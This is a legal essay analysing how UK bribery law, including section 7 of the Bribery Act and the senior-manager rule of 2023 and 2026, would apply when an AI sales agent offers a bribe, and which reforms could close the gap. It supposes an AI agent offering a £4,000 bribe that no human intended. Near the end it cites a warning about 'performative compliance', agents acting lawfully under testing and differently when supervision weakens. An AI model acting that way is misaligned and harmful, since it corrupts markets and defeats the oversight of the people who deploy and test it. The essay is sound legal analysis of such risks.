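Prosecutors do not need section 7 if they can convict the exporter of bribery itself. Until recently, they had little chance of convicting a large company unless someone at the very top took part. Parliament has relaxed this requirement twice since 2023, and a company now commits any crime that one of its senior managers commits while acting within their authority. The change helps prosecutors if a senior manager uses an AI agent to pay a bribe, but not if no human is guilty, because the new rule still requires a crime by a senior manager.

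### From Tesco to Barclays

The leading case on the identification doctrine is *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971). A Tesco shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price, ran out of the cheaper packets and charged a customer the full price. Tesco had a defence if it had taken proper care and the fault lay with "another person", and it blamed the shop's manager. The House of Lords agreed that the manager of one shop in a large chain was "another person" and that his mistake was not the company's. Horder quotes Viscount Dilhorne's test, under which someone can count as the company only if he controls all or part of its operations and is "not responsible to another person in the company" for how he does it.

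In *SFO v Barclays* (2018), the High Court applied the doctrine even more narrowly. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO) alleged that Barclays had concealed extra fees it paid to Qatari investors while raising money during the 2008 financial crisis. The alleged participants included the bank's chief executive. The court still refused to let the case against the bank proceed, because the board had kept the final say. According to the law firm Fieldfisher, the prosecution had to show that the individuals had "complete discretion" or "entire autonomy" over the deal, including signing it off. (The executives who stood trial were later acquitted.)

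On that approach, the exporter might not be guilty of its sales director's £4,000 bribe even if he sat on the board, as long as somebody else had to approve the contract.

### The 2023 and 2026 Acts

The government's *Factsheet* (2023) on the first reform said the law had to suit modern corporations, "particularly large complex structures", and deter senior managers from misusing the authority their companies give them. Section 196 of the 2023 Act, which came into force on 26 December 2023, made an organisation guilty of certain listed economic crimes if a senior manager committed them. Kingsley Napley (2023) notes that the list included Bribery Act offences.

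Section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* replaced section 196 on 29 June 2026 and extended the senior-manager rule to every crime. This made little difference to bribery, which section 196 already covered. The identification doctrine remains available as an alternative, according to Mondaq, though a prosecutor will seldom need it.

Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) reported in May that prosecutors had not yet brought any proceedings under the new rule, section 196. Clifford Chance's *Major changes to corporate criminal liability in the UK* (2026) describes the SFO as looking for a suitable case.

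### An AI agent is not "an individual"

Under section 250(1), a company or partnership of any size "also commits the offence" when one of its senior managers commits a crime within the "actual or apparent scope of their authority".

The definition of "senior manager" is the same as in 2023. A senior manager is "an individual who plays a significant role" either in deciding how to run "the whole or a substantial part" of the organisation's activities, or in actually running them.

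Suppose the exporter's AI agent runs all its overseas sales, picking the customers, setting the prices and dividing the budget between countries. A human with that job would almost certainly be a senior manager. But a senior manager must be an "individual", which in an Act of Parliament ordinarily means a human being. "Individual" is narrower than "person" in section 8 of the Bribery Act, which includes companies, so a prosecutor would find it even harder to argue that it covers software. The senior manager must also commit an offence, which an AI agent cannot do.

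A prosecutor also could not easily argue that Parliament overlooked AI in the 2026 Act, as it had in 2010. Section 248 lets ministers regulate AI services under online safety law, and section 250 defines a senior manager as "an individual". Parliament may not have considered AI managers, since the definition came from the 2023 Act and, according to Slaughter and May, section 250 went through Parliament unchanged. But a court would find it hard to give the term a wider meaning than Parliament had just given it.

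### A bribe ordered by a senior manager

If the sales director told the agent to offer the £4,000, the prosecution must show that he is a senior manager. His job title does not decide this. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) emphasises actual influence over decisions. If he runs overseas sales and they bring in half of the exporter's revenue, he very probably qualifies. If they bring in 3%, his lawyers could argue that he does not manage a substantial part of the business.

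The sales director must also have acted within his authority. The exporter never authorised him to bribe anyone, but that is not a good defence. Horder's later paper, *Corporate Criminal Liability Under the Crime and Policing Bill 2025*, quotes the government's explanatory notes to the 2023 rule, under which it is enough that the manager was authorised to do acts of that type, or that someone in his position would ordinarily do them. The notes give the example of a chief financial officer who lies about the company's finances. The company is liable because making statements about its finances is part of the job. A corrupt offer by a sales director probably falls within his authority too, since his job includes making offers to customers.

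"Apparent" authority, an idea from contract law, is more awkward. Horder cites Lord Denning's example of a managing director whose board forbids him to order goods worth more than £500 without its approval. A supplier who does not know about the limit can still hold the company to a larger order, because managing directors can usually place such orders. Similarly, if the exporter had forbidden its sales director to approve fees above £1,000, a £4,000 fee would exceed his actual authority but might be within his apparent authority.

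Horder questions why apparent authority should matter in a criminal case. The doctrine protects outsiders who rely on appearances in good faith, and their expectations have little to do with whether a company has committed a crime. The objection is particularly strong for bribery, since a purchasing manager who takes a secret payment is not acting in good faith.

If the prosecution proves both points, the exporter is guilty of bribery under section 1 or 6. *Section 250* (Hargreaves, 2026) stresses that this is so however good the company's compliance framework is. The exporter could have tested its agent for months, required two people to approve changes to the agent's instructions and checked every payee. Those steps might win it an acquittal under section 7, but they are no defence to a charge under section 1 or 6.

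A prosecutor may still decide not to charge a company that has good procedures. Slaughter and May suggests that a prosecution may not be in the public interest if, for example, the manager hid the crime from the company and clearly broke its policies. But the exporter would be depending on the prosecutor's judgment instead of a legal right. Slaughter and May also warns that a conviction for the main offence may do more damage than one for failing to prevent bribery, for instance when the company bids for public contracts. A deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) remains available for bribery.

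#### Refused orders and private gain

Section 250 also covers a case that section 7 misses. Suppose the sales director orders the bribe and the AI agent refuses. The director may be guilty of attempted bribery, which cannot trigger section 7. But an attempt is a crime in its own right, so if he is guilty of it and is a senior manager acting within his authority, the exporter is guilty too.

The manager also doesn't have to intend any benefit to the company. The customer's purchasing manager may therefore commit an offence under section 2 by taking the £4,000, and if she is senior enough, the customer might be guilty too, even though it has paid too much for its goods. Its best argument would be that she had no authority. Horder points out that in the law of agency, someone who abuses a power purely for personal gain acts without authority. It is unclear whether a criminal court would apply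 that rule or simply find that choosing suppliers was her job.

### Junior staff, outside firms and unforeseen bribes

If a junior account manager orders the bribe, section 250 does not apply because she is not a senior manager. The exporter can be guilty only under section 7, and it can rely on its procedures as a defence. So even if the same software sends the same £4,000 offer, the exporter could be guilty of bribery itself or have a complete defence, depending on who typed the order.

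In the outsourced case, the rule makes it easier to convict the exporter under section 7, because the outside firm can now be guilty of bribery even if the order came from a manager below its directors.

Under section 250(2), an organisation is not guilty if everything happened outside the UK and it would not have been guilty had it done the acts itself. A foreign firm with no close connection to the UK would normally escape bribery charges for that reason. The exporter should still be liable because section 7(3)(b) of the Bribery Act makes the missing connection irrelevant. However, no court appears to have considered how the two provisions work together.

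In the tolerated case, the prosecution must still prove that the sales director himself committed bribery. His seniority may make it easier to show that he could have stopped the agent, but that alone does not prove the offence.

The unforeseen case stays exactly where it was, because no manager has committed an offence for the exporter to share.

### The supervisor of an AI agent

A company may give one fairly junior employee control over an agent that does the work of a whole department. Suppose an engineer at the exporter writes the agent's instructions, sets its targets and decides which countries it approaches. She has no staff, and five people rank above her. The agent conducts 200,000 negotiations a year, which account for nearly all of the exporter's overseas trade.

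The definition supports treating her as a senior manager, because it refers to managing or organising "activities", not people, and does not mention rank or salary. In Slaughter and May's view, a person's influence in practice is what counts. Horder worries that the definition could include people who mainly follow rules set by others, such as the person who runs a company's IT.

Whether she counts as a senior manager would depend largely on what she can decide. If she chooses the prices and the markets, she organises a large part of the business. If the sales director makes those choices and she turns them into working software, her role is important but mostly technical. An employee who only watches a dashboard and reports faults would have an even weaker claim to be a senior manager. English courts could also read the definition narrowly. Horder reports that Canada's similar rule, which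 refers to a "senior officer", has in practice covered only people responsible for strategic policy.

Even if the engineer is a senior manager, she may lack authority over the relevant kind of act. Her job might be to maintain the agent, while only the sales team can decide what to offer customers. If she secretly told the agent to promise a buyer £4,000, the exporter could argue that making commercial offers was never part of her job. That argument would be weak if she had been adjusting discounts for months and nobody had objected.

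An employee can also become a senior manager without a promotion, because the definition depends on what she does and how much of the business it affects. If the agent handles 5% of the exporter's sales in January and 60% in December, the engineer may have become a senior manager during the year, even though her title and job description stayed the same. A company that identifies its senior managers from an organisation chart would probably miss her.

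A senior manager might not have to be an employee, because the definition does not require it. A vendor's engineer who runs the exporter's overseas sales could arguably be one of the exporter's senior managers. A court may well hesitate to accept this, since the exporter would then be guilty of bribery through someone it does not employ and may never have met.

### Companies with fewer managers

Replacing managers with software reduces the number of people whose bribery can make a company guilty. Suppose the exporter has a sales director and three regional heads, each of whom runs a substantial part of the business. If any of the four pays a bribe, the exporter commits bribery. Now suppose the exporter replaces the regional heads with an AI agent that sets local targets and allocates budgets, leaving only the sales director.

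Horder notes that a company must have at least one human director. But a director who signs whatever the software recommends may not really be making the decisions. For the company to be liable under the rule, a senior manager must also commit a crime. A regional head who negotiated with customers would have known about a £4,000 fee, but a sales director who oversees 200,000 automated negotiations probably would not.

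The sales director, however, now controls more of the business than before. If he gives the agent a corrupt order, the agent can carry it out with every customer, with no regional head to question it. His guilt would make the exporter guilty under section 250. So the rule covers deliberate misuse of an AI agent by the managers who remain, but it gives companies no reason to keep enough managers to notice what the agent does on its own.

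### Horder's objections

Horder thinks Parliament should never have adopted the senior-manager rule. He objects mainly that it violates "fair labelling", the principle that the name of an offence should reflect what the defendant did. He imagines a manager who bribes a customer just after the board has reminded its managers that it will not tolerate corruption. Under the rule, the company is guilty of intentional corruption even though its leaders forbade it. Horder thinks "failure to prevent bribery" would describe the company's part much better.

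Horder argues that the old focus on directors at least had a moral basis. Directors have the highest authority in a company and answer to the outside world for what it does, whereas a senior manager answers to a superior, like any other employee. In his view, the new rule punishes a company for somebody else's crime but treats the crime as the company's own.

The definition is also vague. The Law Commission suggested that if a media company publishes two newspapers, each could be a substantial part of its business, so the senior management of each would count as senior managers. Horder asks what would happen if the company owned a string of local papers whose editors all did the same job. The same problem arises with AI agents. An engineer who supervises one agent covering 40 countries may be a senior manager, while 40 engineers who each supervise an agent for one country may not be, though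 together they do the same work.

He also worries that the lack of a defence may encourage companies to cover up crimes by senior managers. A company that finds a corrupt order in its AI agent's logs has an obvious reason to keep quiet. The danger is smaller for bribery than for many other crimes, because a company that reports itself can hope for a DPA, though prosecutors don't have to offer one.

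The government argues that the rule is needed because the boards of large companies delegate real power to managers whose crimes were not attributed to the company under the old doctrine. Horder replied, when the rule covered only economic crimes, that prosecutors needed it least for these because failure-to-prevent offences already applied to most of them. That is still a fair point about bribery, but section 250 also covers many crimes for which no such offence exists. Horder also reports that most respondents to the Law Commission's consultation saw no merit in the Canadian and Australian versions of the rule. Those respondents included the SFO and the Crown Prosecution Service, which now have to use the British version.

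Horder's argument is persuasive when a rogue manager deceives a careful board, but less persuasive when a sales director controls an AI agent that makes every offer the exporter sends abroad. The exporter may have no sales staff who follow better practices, and the director's instructions to the agent are the company's sales practice. In that case, calling the exporter a briber seems reasonably accurate.

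He prefers a general offence of failing to prevent crime, with a defence for good procedures. That would deal with his objections, but it would still require an associated person to commit a crime, so it would not cover an unforeseen bribe either.

### Officers who look away

Section 250 may also expose more individuals to prosecution. Under section 14 of the Bribery Act, if a company commits an offence under section 1, 2 or 6 with the "consent or connivance" of a senior officer, that officer is guilty too. Consent means knowing about the offence and agreeing to it, while connivance is closer to knowing about it and letting it happen.

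Suppose the exporter's chief executive learns that the sales director has told the agent to offer the £4,000, and says nothing. Under the old doctrine, the exporter might not have been guilty of bribery, and if it wasn't, section 14 could not apply to her. Now the sales director's crime can make the exporter guilty, and the chief executive can then be guilty under section 14 because she stayed silent.

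Section 14 covers a director, manager, secretary or "similar officer". Courts have read "manager" narrowly in comparable laws. In *R v Boal* (1992), the Court of Appeal quashed the fire safety conviction of an assistant manager who had been left in charge of a bookshop, because the law was aimed at people who decide a company's policy. The engineer who supervises the AI agent might therefore be senior enough for her own crime to make the exporter guilty, but too junior to be liable under section 14 for conniving at someone else's.

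Carelessness is not enough to make a senior officer liable under section 14. A chief executive who never asked how the agent won its contracts has not consented to a bribe or connived at one. Some other laws, including the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, do punish officers whose neglect led to the company's offence.

Section 14 also does not make her liable if she discovers that the agent is offering bribes that no human ordered and lets it continue. The exporter does not commit bribery merely because its software makes the offers, so there is no company offence for her to connive at, even though she may well be conniving in the ordinary sense. The prosecution would have to prove that she committed bribery herself by leaving the agent switched on.

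## How could the law reach a bribe that no person intended?

Section 7 does not cover the unforeseen case, in which the exporter's AI agent offers a bribe and no human is guilty of bribery. To cover it, Parliament would have to treat a person as having made the offer with a guilty mind, or create a rule that requires neither an offer by a person nor a guilty mind.

Parliament could also leave the law as it is. Not every gap in liability needs closing, and the Law Commission asks whether a gap is unsatisfactory given the purposes of the law in question. There is a case for closing this one, because a rival loses the contract just as it would if a salesman had offered the bribe. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) calls it "manifestly unjust" for an AI agent to have fewer duties than a human in the same position.

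### Calling the agent an associated person

The simplest amendment, a line in section 8 stating that "person" includes an AI agent, would not make the exporter guilty. The agent would become an associated person because it performs services for the exporter, but section 7 also requires the associated person to be guilty of bribery, which requires intention, knowledge or belief.

Parliament would have to state what counts as an intention in software. A supporter of the amendment might reply that juries could infer an AI agent's intention from what it does, as they do with a salesman. But the law already treats a salesman as having intentions, so the jury only has to decide what they were. If Parliament amended section 8 and left section 7(3) alone, a judge might well conclude that Parliament meant to keep the requirement of a guilty human.

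### A general offence of failing to prevent crime

Horder would make failure to prevent serious crime a general basis of corporate liability, with a defence for companies that have good procedures. He attributes the failure to the board as a whole, which is responsible for preventing crime by everyone who works for the company. Finland has a rule of this kind, under which a company can face a fine if it did not take "the care and diligence necessary for preventing an offence".

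In 2022 the Law Commission declined to propose a general offence of failing to prevent economic crime, because such an offence would overlap with existing ones, according to Norton Rose Fulbright (2022). The Commission suggested several specific offences instead.

A general offence could help if, for example, a manager used the exporter's AI agent to steal a rival's data. It would not help with the unforeseen bribe, because it would still require a crime by an associated person.

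### Judging the offer as if a human had made it

Parliament could instead make the company liable when its AI agent does something that would be bribery if a human did it. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) points out that an AI agent's behaviour can comply with the law or violate it, whatever the agent's legal status.

American legislators have already drafted tests that treat an AI model's conduct as if a human had done it. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a California bill, vetoed in 2024, that covered certain conduct by AI models that would be a crime "if committed by a human". A 2025 bill in Rhode Island would have made some developers strictly liable for certain injuries if the same conduct by an adult "of sound mind" would have been a crime, an intentional civil wrong or negligence.

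For bribery, it is not enough to compare the outward conduct. A payment of £4,000 could be a bribe, a fee or a refund, depending on its purpose, so the law must explain how to identify a purpose. A new offence might read as follows (this wording is illustrative and does not come from any bill):

> A relevant commercial organisation (C) is guilty of an offence if an AI system performing services for or on behalf of C offers, promises or gives an advantage, and a human who did the same with the intention, knowledge or belief suggested by the system's conduct and records would be guilty under section 1 or 6 and would have meant to obtain business or a business advantage for C. It is a defence for C to prove that it had adequate procedures designed to prevent AI systems from acting in this way.

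Parliament could use an existing definition of "AI system". The Law Commission notes that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has one that is similar to the OECD's and covers machines that infer from their input how to generate outputs.

#### Applying the clause

The £4,000 "consulting fee" depended on the exporter winning the contract, and nobody expected any consulting. If a salesman had made that offer, a jury could easily infer that he wanted to influence the purchasing manager's choice. The prosecution could therefore prove its case without showing what the sales director or the engineer knew.

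The exporter would then have to prove that its procedures were adequate. If it had never tested the agent for bribery and had let the agent pay anyone, it would probably be convicted. If it had restricted payees, filtered the agent's emails and retested the agent after each change of model, it would have a good chance of acquittal. Under the present law, the exporter is equally safe in either case.

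The agent's records might also show that there was no bribe. Suppose the agent searched a directory of independent consultants, found the purchasing manager listed there by mistake, and offered her £4,000 for a market report, regardless of who won the contract. A human with the same information would not have known that she worked for the customer. The payment would be an error, but the exporter would not be guilty.

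The clause would also apply if another firm ran the agent on the exporter's behalf. Prosecutors could use it in the tolerated case without proving what the sales director intended. If he ordered a bribe and the agent refused, there would be no offence because no bribe would have been offered.

#### A crime without a criminal

Critics could fairly object that the company would have a criminal conviction although nobody had done anything wicked. Section 7 at least requires a crime by a real person. Horder thinks failure-to-prevent offences label companies fairly because they connect the company to a wrong by someone associated with it, but under the illustrative clause that wrong depends on an intention nobody had.

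But the company's own fault would be much the same as under section 7, because in both cases it would have done too little to prevent corrupt offers made on its behalf. Parliament could also name the offence accurately, for example "failing to prevent a corrupt offer by an AI system", so that the name does not imply anyone is a briber.

If it still seemed unfair to make the company prove its innocence, Parliament could require the prosecution to prove negligence. The Law Commission's *Corporate criminal liability*, a web page summarising its 2022 options paper, says a court should be able to convict a company of a negligence offence for "collective negligence", even if no individual was negligent. This would suit a case in which the engineer, the finance team and the sales director each did slightly too little. But the prosecution would need test results and logs that the company holds.

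Inferring intention from software may also be difficult in practice. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached a result, but they suggest also using other evidence, such as the information the system had, its instructions and how its developer trained it. They think the law can adopt whichever approach best protects society without settling whether AI systems really have mental states, just as it attributes guilty minds to companies despite philosophical objections.

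That argument works well for the illustrative clause, because the jury would only have to decide what the same behaviour would suggest about a human, not whether the software wanted anything.

### Finding the intention in the company's systems

Another approach is to look for the guilty mind in the way the company works. Horder describes a proposal by the legal scholar Elise Bant, who argues that a court can infer a company's intention from systems and processes that lead its employees to do wrong. Under a related rule in Australian federal law, a company may have authorised an offence if its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated it.

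Under this approach, a prosecutor would point to the exporter's sales targets, its unrestricted payments and its lack of supervision. If that arrangement regularly produced bribes, a court could find that the exporter intended them.

Horder rejects the approach, as did the Law Commission in its 2022 paper. He asks what should happen if the bad practices were confined to one part of an otherwise honest firm. He also argues that bribery is an act at a particular moment, whereas a system or culture is a continuing state of affairs that can at most explain why someone paid a bribe.

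His second argument is weaker when the system is an AI agent, because the exporter's sales system did make the offer, in a timestamped email. But Bant's theory still fits the unforeseen case poorly. If an agent offers bribes in 19 out of 20 close negotiations, the company's system is plausibly set up to bribe, though someone has probably noticed by then. If it offers a bribe in one negotiation out of 10,000, the offer looks more like a malfunction than a corporate policy.

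Mihailis Diamantis, an American law professor, goes further in *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020). He starts from the philosophical theory that a person's mind can include outside aids to thinking, such as a notebook. He argues that the law should sometimes treat a company as knowing what is on its servers and intending what its automated systems decide.

If the agent were part of the exporter's mind in this way, the exporter itself could be guilty of bribery under section 1. It would then have no procedures defence, even if it had tested the agent for months. Diamantis reasonably worries that companies will escape liability as they replace employees with algorithms, but the illustrative clause addresses this concern without treating a careful company as a deliberate briber.

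### Giving the software legal duties

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law impose duties directly on AI agents without making them legal persons. They call an entity with duties a "legal actor", whether or not it has rights. The law already separates rights from duties, for example by protecting young children while expecting less of them than of adults. They accept that we should blame the stabber and not the knife, but if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, they think it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

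Their proposal would require developers to design AI agents to refuse illegal orders, at least where the stakes are high. They are most concerned about highly capable agents working for governments. More than forty scholars discussed the idea at a workshop in August 2025, though the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) does not claim that the participants reached a consensus.

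The exporter's agent would have broken a duty not to offer bribes, but no one would be punished for that alone. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore also suggest duties for the people and companies behind an agent. A developer might have to take reasonable care to make its agents "law-following", and a deployer might be strictly liable if its agent was not law-following.

It is unclear whether this would cover the unforeseen bribe. O'Keefe and colleagues expect even law-following agents to break the law occasionally, and treat liability for those violations as a separate question. An agent that behaves properly in 9,999 negotiations out of 10,000 might count as law-following, and the exporter would then have broken no duty by using it.

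Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, argues that UK law already has a model for such an entity. An authorised unit trust is an investment fund that is not a legal person but has its own pool of assets and needs approval from the Financial Conduct Authority. An AI agent could similarly have a fund from which to pay penalties, and need approval before use. The comparison is useful for collecting money but less so for proving a crime, because a unit trust has a manager and a trustee whose knowledge a court can examine, while an AI agent might pay a bribe that no person intended.

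Her main criticism is that nobody can yet guarantee an agent will keep following the law. She warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent behaves lawfully during tests and differently once supervision weakens. She recommends monitoring and controls after deployment. These would help, but a company should also face consequences for bribes that get through.

Even an AI agent that obeyed existing law perfectly might cause harm. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that some actions that are harmless when humans take them are harmful at the speed or scale of AI. A £30 lunch for one buyer may be ordinary hospitality. If an agent bought lunch for every buyer in an industry just before each of them awarded a contract, it might do a lot of damage without offering anything a court would recognise as a bribe.

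### Making the agent a legal person

The Law Commission describes legal personality for AI as a "potentially radical" option and does not recommend it. Personality is often understood as a bundle of rights and obligations. Parliament could choose which to include, and would also have to decide which systems qualified. Theorists have suggested tests based on autonomy, awareness and intentionality, but the Commission says it is not clear that any current system is advanced enough to qualify.

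The Commission's reasons for giving AI systems legal personality are that it could fill gaps in liability, encourage innovation by separating developers from their systems' liabilities, and give the systems a reason to develop safely. But companies might use AI systems as "liability shields", and letting a system hold the money it needed to pay claims would be complicated. In 2017, the European Parliament raised the possibility of a new legal status for robots. A group of experts replied in an open letter that legal personality for robots would be ethically and legally inappropriate.

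Giving the AI agent legal personality might make the exporter more exposed under section 7, because the agent could then be an associated person. But the agent would also have to be guilty of bribery, so Parliament would still need a rule about its intention. The risk that legal personality would shield the exporter is more serious in civil claims, where the exporter could tell a claimant to sue an agent that owns nothing.

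Parliament could respond by requiring every agent to have a fund or insurance. But if the exporter paid for the fund, a fine on the agent would be an indirect fine on the exporter.

### Lessons from self-driving cars

Self-driving cars raise a similar problem, because software can do something that would be a crime if a human driver did it. *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles* (Reichman and Gallagher, 2019) describes an early consultation in which the Law Commission and its Scottish counterpart suggested that an organisation should put each driving system forward for authorisation and take legal responsibility for its safety. If the car then drove in a way that would be criminal for a human, a regulator could order improvements, fine the organisation or withdraw the authorisation. The person in the driving seat would not be criminally responsible for how the car drove itself.

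The consultation also asked whether companies should face new offences when their wrongdoing caused death or serious injury. One possible model it listed was a failure-to-prevent offence, such as the one in the Bribery Act. Reichman and Gallagher thought this could be "a radical departure", since such offences had covered only financial crime and depended on a crime by an associated person. They found it unclear how the model would work for cars.

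The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 broadly adopted the regulatory approach, with authorisation, fines and protection for the person in the driving seat. It also made it a crime to withhold certain safety information or give false information, but did not create a failure-to-prevent offence.

A similar scheme for AI sales agents could punish the exporter for an unforeseen bribe without proof of a guilty mind. But licensing would be much harder, because each deployer gives a sales agent its own targets, instructions and budget, while a car's driving system behaves in much the same way whoever owns the car. A regulator could not realistically approve every combination, and none has that job now.

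Parliament could avoid licensing by creating a general duty to control the risk. Horder contrasts failure-to-prevent offences with the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, under which a company can be guilty of exposing people to danger even if nobody is hurt. The Online Safety Act 2023 similarly requires the largest platforms to have systems that reduce fraudulent advertising. An equivalent duty for AI agents would apply before any bribe occurred, regardless of the intention behind a particular offer.

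Horder thinks this model suits areas with an expert regulator that can advise companies as well as punish them. Outside the financial sector, prosecutors have no duty to advise companies on preventing economic crime. He also cites Karen Woody's criticism of American authorities for penalising companies over poor internal controls without proving that anyone paid a bribe. The exporter might reasonably object that it should be told what controls the law expects before it is fined for not having them. Parliament could meet this objection by requiring a regulator to publish standards, though that would cost money.

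Parliament could more easily copy the self-driving rules about information. Giannini and Kwik note that some laws and proposals include offences for producers who mislead users about what a system can do. A 12-person firm has to rely heavily on its vendor, so it would benefit from a law that punished vendors for falsely claiming to have tested a sales agent for bribery.

Giannini and Kwik are also wary of requiring a human to supervise AI at all times, because this often removes the benefit of automation and can make the supervisor a scapegoat. Requiring an employee to approve all 200,000 of the exporter's yearly negotiations would have both faults.

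### Relying on other laws

Parliament might prefer to wait, because no AI agent is known to have paid an unforeseen bribe in real business. Other laws already limit how much the exporter could gain from such a bribe.

The customer probably has the best remedy. In civil law, a secret payment to the other side's representative can be a bribe whatever the payer's motive, and the customer can usually cancel the contract and recover the money. The exporter might argue that it did not know about the payment, and it is uncertain how a court would treat that argument when software made the payment. The customer must also find out about the bribe, which the purchasing manager has good reason to hide.

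Money-laundering law could apply to the profits. If the manager took the £4,000 in return for choosing the exporter, she committed a crime under section 2 of the Bribery Act. The income from the contract might then be criminal property under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, even though nobody at the exporter committed the original crime. Staff who discovered the bribe and went on handling that income could be guilty of money laundering, unless they first reported the matter to the authorities and got consent. The exporter might have a defence to some charges if it had supplied goods worth the price. None of this applies unless the exporter's staff suspect something.

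Accounting rules apply earlier but have less force. The Companies Act 2006 requires a company to keep records that show and explain its transactions, and an entry that lists a bribe as a consulting fee does not do that. The company's officers can be guilty of an offence if the records are inadequate, but they have a defence if they acted honestly and the failure was excusable. They could often use this defence if no one foresaw the bribe.

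Financial firms face stricter rules. In 2009 the Financial Services Authority, then the UK's financial regulator, fined the insurance broker Aon £5.25 million for weak controls against bribery, without having to prove that anyone had paid a bribe. Its successor could fine a broker on the same basis if the broker's AI agent offered bribes that nobody intended. The exporter sells goods, so it has no equivalent regulator.
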